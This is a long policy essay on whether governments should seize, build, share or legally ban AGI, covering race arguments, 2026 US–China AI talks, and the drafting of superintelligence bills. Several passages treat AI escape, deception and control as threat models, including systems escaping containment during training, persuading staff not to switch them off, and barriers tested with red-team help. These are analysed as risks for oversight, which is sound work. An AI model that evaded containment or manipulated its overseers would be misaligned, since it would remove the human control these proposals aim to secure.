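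Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the AI companies. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He considers the issue one of sovereignty, and suggests that the government use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Even Sam Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

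But a government can seize a dangerous system without continuing to develop it, just as police who find a half-built bomb take it away without finishing it. A government that took over OpenAI could stop the largest training runs on the first day, guard the model weights and assign the staff to safety work. The danger is therefore a reason to take AGI away from companies, but it supports renouncing AGI at least as well as it supports a state monopoly. Ackerman wonders whether the laboratories are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and neither would be a reason for the state to continue their work.

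The state could use the Defense Production Act either to build AGI itself or to stop private laboratories from building it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that, read literally, the act might let the president monopolise the computing power that AGI needs. This would effectively ban large private training runs without formal nationalisation, although experts dispute whether it would work in practice. The president could cut off private laboratories in this way without starting a public one.

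This reply creates a small problem for the longer version of the exclusion argument, under which the state may not own AGI. A government that confiscates an AGI system owns it, at least until the system is destroyed. The rule would need an exception for custody, much as a ban on owning explosives needs one for bomb squads.

The decisions to take over AGI development and to continue it are also harder to separate in politics than in logic. After a takeover, the government would have thousands of engineers on its payroll, data centres ready to run, and generals asking what the models could do for them. The United States kept making atomic bombs after Congress took nuclear material out of private hands in 1946. Anyone who supports seizure as a way to stop AGI should want the authorising law to specify what happens afterwards.

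### Building AGI before a rival does

In November 2024 the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress non-binding advice, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. President Trump's Genesis Mission, launched a year later, was also compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, mainly through the Department of Energy's laboratories.

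In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence but give an example of why a government might choose one. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If American officials consider these outcomes equally bad, building cuts the estimated risk of disaster from 20% to 10%.

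The same choice looks worse for humanity as a whole. If the state holds back, China builds in 20% of cases. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping, the chance that anyone loses control is then 2%, compared with 10% if the state builds. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call this position extreme and don't rely on it, since they think racing is bad for the countries that race.

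The example depends on the United States knowing its own risk. Building is the safer choice only if that risk is below 20%, and a team rushing to beat China might easily exceed that. A government that has not demonstrated containment cannot be confident whether its risk is below 20%.

The 20% is not fixed either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke it into doing so. An American crash programme intended to beat China might therefore cause China to race.

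### Why a race might have no winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that make people want to race, and argue that the same assumptions make a race disastrous:

1. Coming second is intolerable only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
2. That advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If it built up slowly, rivals would keep pace, or see it coming and interfere.
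3. Sudden progress is also the most dangerous kind, because methods of control that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and nobody would have time to develop new ones.
4. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too.

A country that won the race and lost control of its system would therefore be as helpless as the country it had beaten. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled system could destroy what the winner was trying to protect. The few people who commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

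A war might also start before anyone built AGI. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent could attack its rival's data centres before that happened. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a country to race without running this risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but this would be difficult because the project would need so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to pause for safety.

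Theft makes the project even harder to keep secret. Rivals will keep up if spies can copy its work, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project, and will have more reason to attack if spies can't.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also reject a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they don't propose a general halt. They expect countries to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and hope the threat will deter everyone from trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses less confidence that cyberattacks would work. It also says it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that appears harmless, but that one of them might take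 the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. If the threat became credible only then, it would come rather late to deter a bid for dominance.

The conclusion that nobody can win depends on strong assumptions. If one country had worked out how to contain its system, it could win. If each had a 90% chance of keeping control, a race would be reckless, but the winner would probably survive. The argument also applies better to superintelligence than to AGI. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would matter less. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a race is less dangerous, but countries also have less reason to enter one, because they could survive coming second.

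Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. A country receives:

| | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **By holding back** | 10 | 0 |
| **By racing** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so with these payoffs a country needs only a little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

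Suppose instead that racing alone were worth 12 rather than 2. Racing would then be worth 1 + 11q, which is always more than 10q, so each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Racers and their critics therefore disagree largely about what a lone winner would get. Officials who expect to control superintelligence will put the figure near 12, and those who expect to lose control of it will put it near 2 or lower. Evidence about containment could change their minds, so a government that refuses to wait for it is choosing to race without knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

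### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States spent much of 2026 talking about AI, which could build some of the trust needed for restraint. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the first step in May, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China that their governments would hold talks on AI.

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also promised to speed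 up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The dialogue's name is misleading. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that he had signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term. A promise about "SI" may therefore be about AI in general, including ordinary chatbots, rather than superintelligence in particular.

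Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they also discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it means. Shortly before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

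Trump and Xi were further apart on regulation. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific promise was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed to this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

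Neither government has announced anything that would stop it from building AGI or let the other check what it was building. Keeping a human in charge of missile launches does not limit what a laboratory may train. The incident channel is more relevant to containment, because if an escaped American system broke into Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that it was not an attack. But that would help only after containment had failed. The talks are weak evidence against the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. Xi has publicly asked for more coordination than Trump will accept, but asking requires no commitment and may suit a country that is behind.

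### Building AGI to find out whether it can be contained

A government could also argue that safety requires it to build AGI, because a barrier that contains today's models may not contain AGI. On this view, somebody will eventually have to test a barrier on AGI itself, and a public laboratory with no investors to satisfy may be the best place to do so.

Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that developers cannot yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that they may still be unable to when they are ready to train them. But she argues that a government project should insist on a safety case anyway, and concludes that it will probably have to pause.

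If the only way to find out whether AGI stays contained is to build it, the first attempt is a gamble, and calling it a test does not reduce the risk. Engineers can learn from a crash test because they can build another car, but a failure to contain AGI may not allow a second attempt.

However, a public laboratory could learn a good deal about containment without building AGI. It could let a current model attack a barrier with extra help, such as the barrier's source code, a stolen password and a team of human hackers. If the barrier still held, it might also hold against a more capable model without that help. This is probably the best way to use tests of a weaker model as evidence about a more capable one, but human helpers can only stand in for abilities that humans have.

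The laboratory could also measure how the escape rate changes as models improve. Suppose one attempt in a million succeeds at the first level, one in 100,000 at the second and one in 10,000 at the third. The obvious forecast for the fourth level is one in 1,000, so a regulator with a limit of one in 5,000 should refuse permission to build it. A good trend is less informative, because even if the rate had stayed at one in a million, the fourth model might have a new ability that defeated the barrier. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such abilities can surprise even a model's developers.

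Smaller steps between tests would reduce the chance of a surprise. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power, which also accounts for better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at a sixfold one. On the way to a hundredfold increase, a developer would stop to test six times under OpenAI's rule and twice under Google DeepMind's.

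Each permission would also have to come before training. A sufficiently capable model might escape during training, so tests of the finished model would come too late to justify building it. The evidence for each step therefore has to come from the previous model.

Staged research can therefore justify a small step up in capability, if the barrier has held against attackers with extra help and an outside judge accepts the forecast. A leap to AGI is much harder to justify this way. Staged research also gives no reason for the state, rather than a company, to do the building. Under the exclusion argument, a government can study the containment of weaker models, including those companies have already made, and good results would support a company's application to take the next step as much as a public laboratory's.

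### A government project designed for caution

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should bring AGI development into a single government project, but proposes seven features that would make such a project safer:

- Staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
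- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, though a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or forbids each major step.
- Auditors check that the project follows its own safety rules, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of a model.
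- A verification project, perhaps at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, works out how to check that countries are keeping to a future agreement to limit AI.
- A plan for automated research sets limits on what AI systems may do without supervision and directs some of their work towards safety.

Some of these would address the failures of 2026, such as OpenAI's two-month delay in acting on a warning about its agents. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency channel like CRITIC, which American officials have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

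The power to halt a training run is based partly on Toyota's practice of letting any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. In the AGI project, one designated person would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to persuade people not to switch it off. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a spy could abuse this power to delay the work. Requiring senior approval for any halt of more than about an hour would limit the delay.

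The board comes closest to meeting the exclusion argument's condition. Technical staff would have to present it with a safety case before and after the main training run, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. The board would set the acceptable level of risk, and work could continue only if well over half of the board's members agreed. If the board set a numerical limit for each model and held to it, the project would have a stated capability, a stated probability of failure and evidence in advance.

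It is less clear that the board would be independent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members in much the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. A president who had staked the country's security on winning a race would therefore nominate the people with the power to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the pressure to win, and expects that a project without strong safeguards would favour staff whose assessments were less cautious and might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of falling behind.

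A single national project would have one advantage over competing companies, because it could set the same limits for all domestic work without the risk that a less careful American firm would overtake it. But it would still have foreign rivals, and they are the usual reason for starting such a project.

### A project shared among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that companies, the United States and its allies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at a few highly secure sites. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it went well, absorb the remaining rival projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects this partnership to be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening than a project run by one company or one country.

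Belfield combines this with regulation. Developers might first have to submit a safety case for each planned training run, and governments might later require advance approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor each country's rules. Countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced chips. This threat could work because chip supply is so concentrated. One to three companies dominate many steps in AI chip production, whereas the sensitive goods used in nuclear technology each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

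Allies could judge each other's evidence more independently than an American board could judge an American project. But every member of the partnership would have invested in its success and would share the fear that China might get ahead. An international agency with the power to forbid a training run would be a better judge, especially if it employed inspectors from countries outside the partnership. Belfield gives the agency the more limited task of checking that national regulators do their jobs.

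The order of events is also a weakness, because agreements with adversaries come only after the allies have built the largest AI project in the world. China might find this almost as threatening as an American project, and if it responded by racing, the allies would lose much of the safety they gained by merging their efforts. Starting talks with China before the pilot would reduce that danger, though it might also give China a chance to delay the project.

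### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would make any AGI project more dangerous. He expects the leaders of the first project to hide their success for months while they use AGI to build something stronger. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe.

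Involving the government might make this worse. Kokotajlo expects a company to bring in the White House partly for protection, because a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept Congress uninformed but did not stop Soviet spies, and Kokotajlo expects the same of a secret AGI project. He used to worry that openness would intensify the race, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, secrecy mainly excludes people who might notice a mistake.

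Kokotajlo proposes that developers publish what their best internal models can do, let employees criticise the safety case in public, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not copy them. He estimates that these measures would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

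Giving 10,000 people access to an AGI system would also give it 10,000 more people to persuade or deceive, which is a serious drawback if the aim is containment. A project could avoid most of this risk by publishing its evidence widely and letting a much smaller group of outsiders test the system. This openness would also help Hastings-Woodhouse's board, because its members could hear from experts the project had not chosen.

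Openness alone, though, would not satisfy the exclusion argument. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, so thousands of researchers could find a safety case inadequate and the project could still continue. To satisfy the argument, the project would also need a board that could refuse permission and whose members did not owe their jobs to the project's sponsors.

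Such a project could meet the condition only by agreeing not to build AGI until the board was satisfied, which might take decades or never happen. Until then, it would consist of containment research and an inspectorate. A government could set up both without committing itself to building AGI, and its inspectors would then have no stake in defending a project of their own.

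## Writing a prohibition that binds the state

A government that promised not to build AGI until an outside judge was satisfied would need to put the promise into law. Otherwise the promise would last only as long as the officials who made it stayed in office. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23 as S. 5493, shows how hard such a law is to write. Its sponsors want nobody to build superintelligence, but its wording may not cover the US government.

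### What the bill would do

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill permanently bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also permanently bans systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A separate pause would stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as in Sanders's ownership bill. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a national bank needs one from the Treasury. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final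 approval before releasing it to the public.

The pause would therefore end when the department was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to contain AGI. A president could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the rules and the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolving them.

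The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress soon, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. Still, several current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the ban. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

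### How the definition changed in three weeks

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors announced the ban before releasing the bill's full text. The definition of superintelligence had narrowed by the time the bill was introduced. The announced wording, "match or exceed", would have covered AGI, whereas the introduced version requires a system to exceed people, and to do so in most domains or tasks rather than "a broad range" of them.

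But the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. An AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks can presumably do AI research, so it would have at least one of these. The bill would still ban AGI, but a prosecutor would have to use the list of precursors rather than the definition of superintelligence.

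### Whether the bill outlaws AI that people already use

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, argues that the list covers AI already in use. The best evidence comes from the sponsors, who complained in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with the research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers any system that can automate it.

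According to Reason, the ban would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying these systems, even inside a company. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so an engineer could go to prison without having meant to build anything illegal.

Recklessness is a sensible standard for this danger, because hardly anyone would lose control of AGI on purpose, but it becomes harsh when combined with a vague list. Almost any improvement in a model's reasoning "could lead to" superintelligence, and an engineer cannot avoid a risk that the law does not describe. The sponsors could fix much of this by setting measurable limits, such as on how much a model can speed up AI research.

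Casar has said publicly that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. This does not answer the criticism, because the models most likely to produce breakthroughs are also the most likely to have a listed ability. Sanders responded more directly, telling reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On that view, a law that covers today's best models is working as intended. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by making it less capable.

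Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weak if the harm would be irreversible, because a court could do little about it afterwards. American law already forbids people to keep anthrax for use as a weapon, whether or not they have hurt anyone.

Other critics object more to the bill's timing than to its wording. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department and the State Department seek such an agreement, but the American pause would take effect whether or not they reached one.

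### Whether "no person" includes the government

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but his government might well want to build what the bill forbids, so it matters whether the ban would apply to the government.

American courts usually assume that the word "person" in a law excludes the government. The leading recent case is *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail owned a patent on a method of handling undeliverable letters, and the Postal Service had the Patent Office cancel it through a special procedure open to any "person". The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Postal Service could not use the procedure, because a federal agency is not a "person" unless the law's text or context shows that Congress meant to include it.

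In that case the presumption kept the government from using a benefit, but under the AI ban it would free the government from a burden. The Pentagon could argue that a law under which "no person" may develop a system does not apply to the Pentagon.

The presumption is not absolute. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had to obey a law saying that no person could intercept a phone call without the sender's permission. A judge might read the AI ban the same way, since superintelligence would be as dangerous in a military laboratory as in a private one. But the penalties and the charter rules suggest that Congress had companies and individuals in mind. The penalties include dissolution, which a court can't impose on the Army, and the charter rules apply to companies.

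The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a ban on any "person or entity", but Reason describes the introduced bill's rule on precursor systems as applying to any "person". The announced wording would have been safer, because "entity" is broader and has no such well-known presumption attached. With either wording, a definition that named federal agencies and the armed forces would settle the question.

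Even if the government were exempt, its contractors would not automatically be. OpenAI is a "person" in law, and would probably remain one while working for the Pentagon. The government might then be free to build superintelligence only with its own employees, and *Nardone* might apply even to them. Few leading AI researchers work for the government, so this would be a serious obstacle, but Congress could remove it with a single sentence authorising the contracts.

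Britain has a similar presumption. In 2017 its Supreme Court held that the national ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown, so it did not apply in state-run prisons. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a British bill against superintelligence drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Bills of that type rarely become law, but if this one did, it would have to state expressly that it binds the Crown.

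A treaty avoids part of this problem because its obligations fall on governments. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would be such a treaty. Each country would still need its own law to bind its agencies in its own courts.

### The nuclear law the sponsors chose as a model

The nuclear law to which the sponsors compare their penalties leaves room for a government arsenal.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it a crime for any person to make, acquire or possess an atomic weapon, but another section lets the Energy Department develop and produce them as long as the president consents at least once a year. A ban on superintelligence that copied this law would give the state a monopoly on building it.

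The comparison isn't exact on penalties either. Making an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years in prison. The 20-year maximum applies to a different crime, helping a foreign terrorist power with its nuclear weapons programme.

The Atomic Energy Act is still a useful model for drafting. It defines "person" to include every government agency except the commission, so its ban on making nuclear weapons covers the Agriculture Department as well as private citizens. Congress made the exception because it wanted the commission to be the only builder. If Congress wanted nobody to build AGI, it could use the same definition without the exception.

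Congress has also restricted the government's own weapons research. In 1993 it passed the Spratt–Furse amendment, which barred the Secretary of Energy from research that could lead to the production of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons. The amendment made clear who was bound by naming the official in charge of the work. But the Bush administration complained that the wording discouraged legitimate research, much as Reason complains about "could lead to" in the AI bill, and Congress repealed the amendment in 2003. Because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later one might repeal even a well-drafted ban on state AGI during an arms race.

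### Three possible triggers

A ban must specify what makes a project illegal. This trigger could be what the system can do, how much computing went into training it, or the builder's failure to show that it is contained.

| Trigger | Who measures it | When they can know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evaluators who test the model | During or after training | The model may exist before anyone knows it is illegal |
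| Training compute | The builder, with checks by whoever can inspect the chips | Before training | Better methods get more ability from less computing |
| No demonstration of containment | An outside judge | Before training, from evidence about earlier models | A lenient judge approves too much, and an impossible standard approves nothing |

Capability is closest to the danger, which is why the bill uses it for the permanent ban. But evaluators have to decide which tasks count. Suppose a model beats people on 90% of mathematical and programming tasks and 20% of all others. On a test with 50 tasks of each kind, it wins 55 out of 100 and is a superintelligence under the bill. If the test has 30 mathematical and programming tasks and 70 others, it wins only 41 and is legal. Evaluators also have to decide whether "human" performance means an average adult's or the best expert's in each subject,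 which could make more difference than the choice of tasks.

The timing is a bigger problem for containment, because a model could escape during training, before a test could show that it was illegal.

Compute is much easier to measure in advance. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the bill's limit. An inspector can check the builder's figure against the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach the limit.

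But compute is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after four years a builder could match a 10^25-operation model with about 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the limit. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each lower threshold would cover more harmless projects. The threshold also doesn't cover what happens after training, such as running thousands of copies together.

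The containment trigger follows from the exclusion argument. Under this trigger, unclear evidence counts against the builder, whereas under the others an official has to show that the system is too capable or too large. But the law also needs another measure to decide who has to apply, because otherwise even a student training a small model to sort photographs would have to write a safety case.

The law could therefore use each trigger for a different purpose. Compute would determine which projects need permission, since everyone can know it beforehand. Containment evidence would determine which of those could go ahead. Capability tests during training would show whether the judge's forecast was right, and a surprising result would stop the run. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would already submit plans before development, and those plans could include the containment evidence. The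 bill would have to require the department to reject any plan without a convincing case for containment, and to apply the same test to plans from other departments.

### A bill that would consider nationalisation

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a different approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would have the Energy Secretary set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Congress Docket puts the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar limit.

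Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and model weights. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, anyone who deployed a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The programme would develop containment protocols and run classified tests, with attempts to defeat a model's safeguards at least as determined as those expected in real use. Congress Docket reports that the bill treats loss of control and scheming as "adverse" incidents, so the programme might collect some of the failure rates needed to judge containment. A broader bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department programme with the same name and a similar purpose.

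The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department draw up options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill itself does not ban superintelligence or nationalise anything, and Congress would still have to vote on whatever the department proposed.

The bill therefore leaves open the choice that the exclusion argument would rule out. Under that argument, evidence that superintelligence was coming, without evidence that anyone could contain it, would be a reason for the state to stay out, but Hawley and Blumenthal would treat it as a reason to consider taking over. Under the exclusion argument, the state could take over to prevent superintelligence, if the law allowed for custody, but not to manage its development.

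The Energy Department might also have a conflict of interest if it both tested private systems and recommended whether to nationalise them. It runs the national laboratories, which would be obvious candidates to house a government AGI project, so it could end up owning the systems it assessed.

### What a rule matching the argument would need

Congress would first have to state explicitly that the rule applies to the state. The safest way is to combine the methods it has already used, by defining "person" to include every federal agency and also naming the officials who may not build AGI or pay anyone else to. Criminal penalties would not be enough, because the Justice Department answers to the president and would be reluctant to prosecute people for carrying out the president's orders. Congress could also ban spending public money on the work, since auditors can trace money and a large training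 run costs too much to hide easily in a small budget.

The rule would also need an outside judge whose refusal was final. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could judge OpenAI's evidence, but its secretary would sit in the cabinet and could hardly refuse a project the president wanted. The advisory board in the bill would be more independent but could only give advice. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office defines another possible judge, an "independent verification organization". Such a body might work for a state project if neither the laboratory nor the president could choose, pay or dismiss it. A panel with foreign members would come closest to full independence, but the military would resist it most.

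Unlike a permanent ban on superintelligence, a prohibition based on the exclusion argument needs a procedure for lifting it. The law could let the judge approve one increase in capability at a time, after a builder had shown that the chance of escape was below a limit set by Congress. Congress should set that limit before anyone applies, because a government that has already spent billions on a project will be tempted to choose a limit that the project meets. Each approval would cover only the system described in the application, and the judge would need the power to withdraw it if new evidence appeared.

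Public shareholding makes the rule harder to write. The bill forbids people to possess or fund a system with a precursor ability, but a company's models belong to the company, so its shareholders do not possess them. The Treasury would probably not be funding the models either if it received its shares for free, as it would under the Sanders ownership bill. A law against owning AGI could therefore leave a state free to own half of a company that was building it.

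If the Treasury had to sell its half of the company, the state would no longer own part of an uncontained system, but the buyer would. A better rule would require a shareholder vote on any AGI project that lacked approval, and require the Treasury to vote against it. With exactly half of the votes, the Treasury could block the project.

The two Sanders bills would also conflict when a company broke the law. If the government dissolved a $1 trillion company, the public's half, worth $500 billion on paper, would lose most of its value. Officials would have a strong reason to find a milder punishment, so nobody responsible for the fund should decide whether to prosecute.

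If every company were under the same ban, most of this would be unnecessary, since no law-abiding company would have uncontained AGI for the Treasury to own. The state would need an exception only for systems it had seized. The American law on chemical weapons has a similar exception, which lets government agencies keep weapons that are awaiting destruction. The United States joined the treaty against chemical weapons in 1997 and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023, years behind schedule. Deleting a model takes far less time than burning nerve gas, so an exception for AGI could set a deadline of days and require an outside inspector to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.
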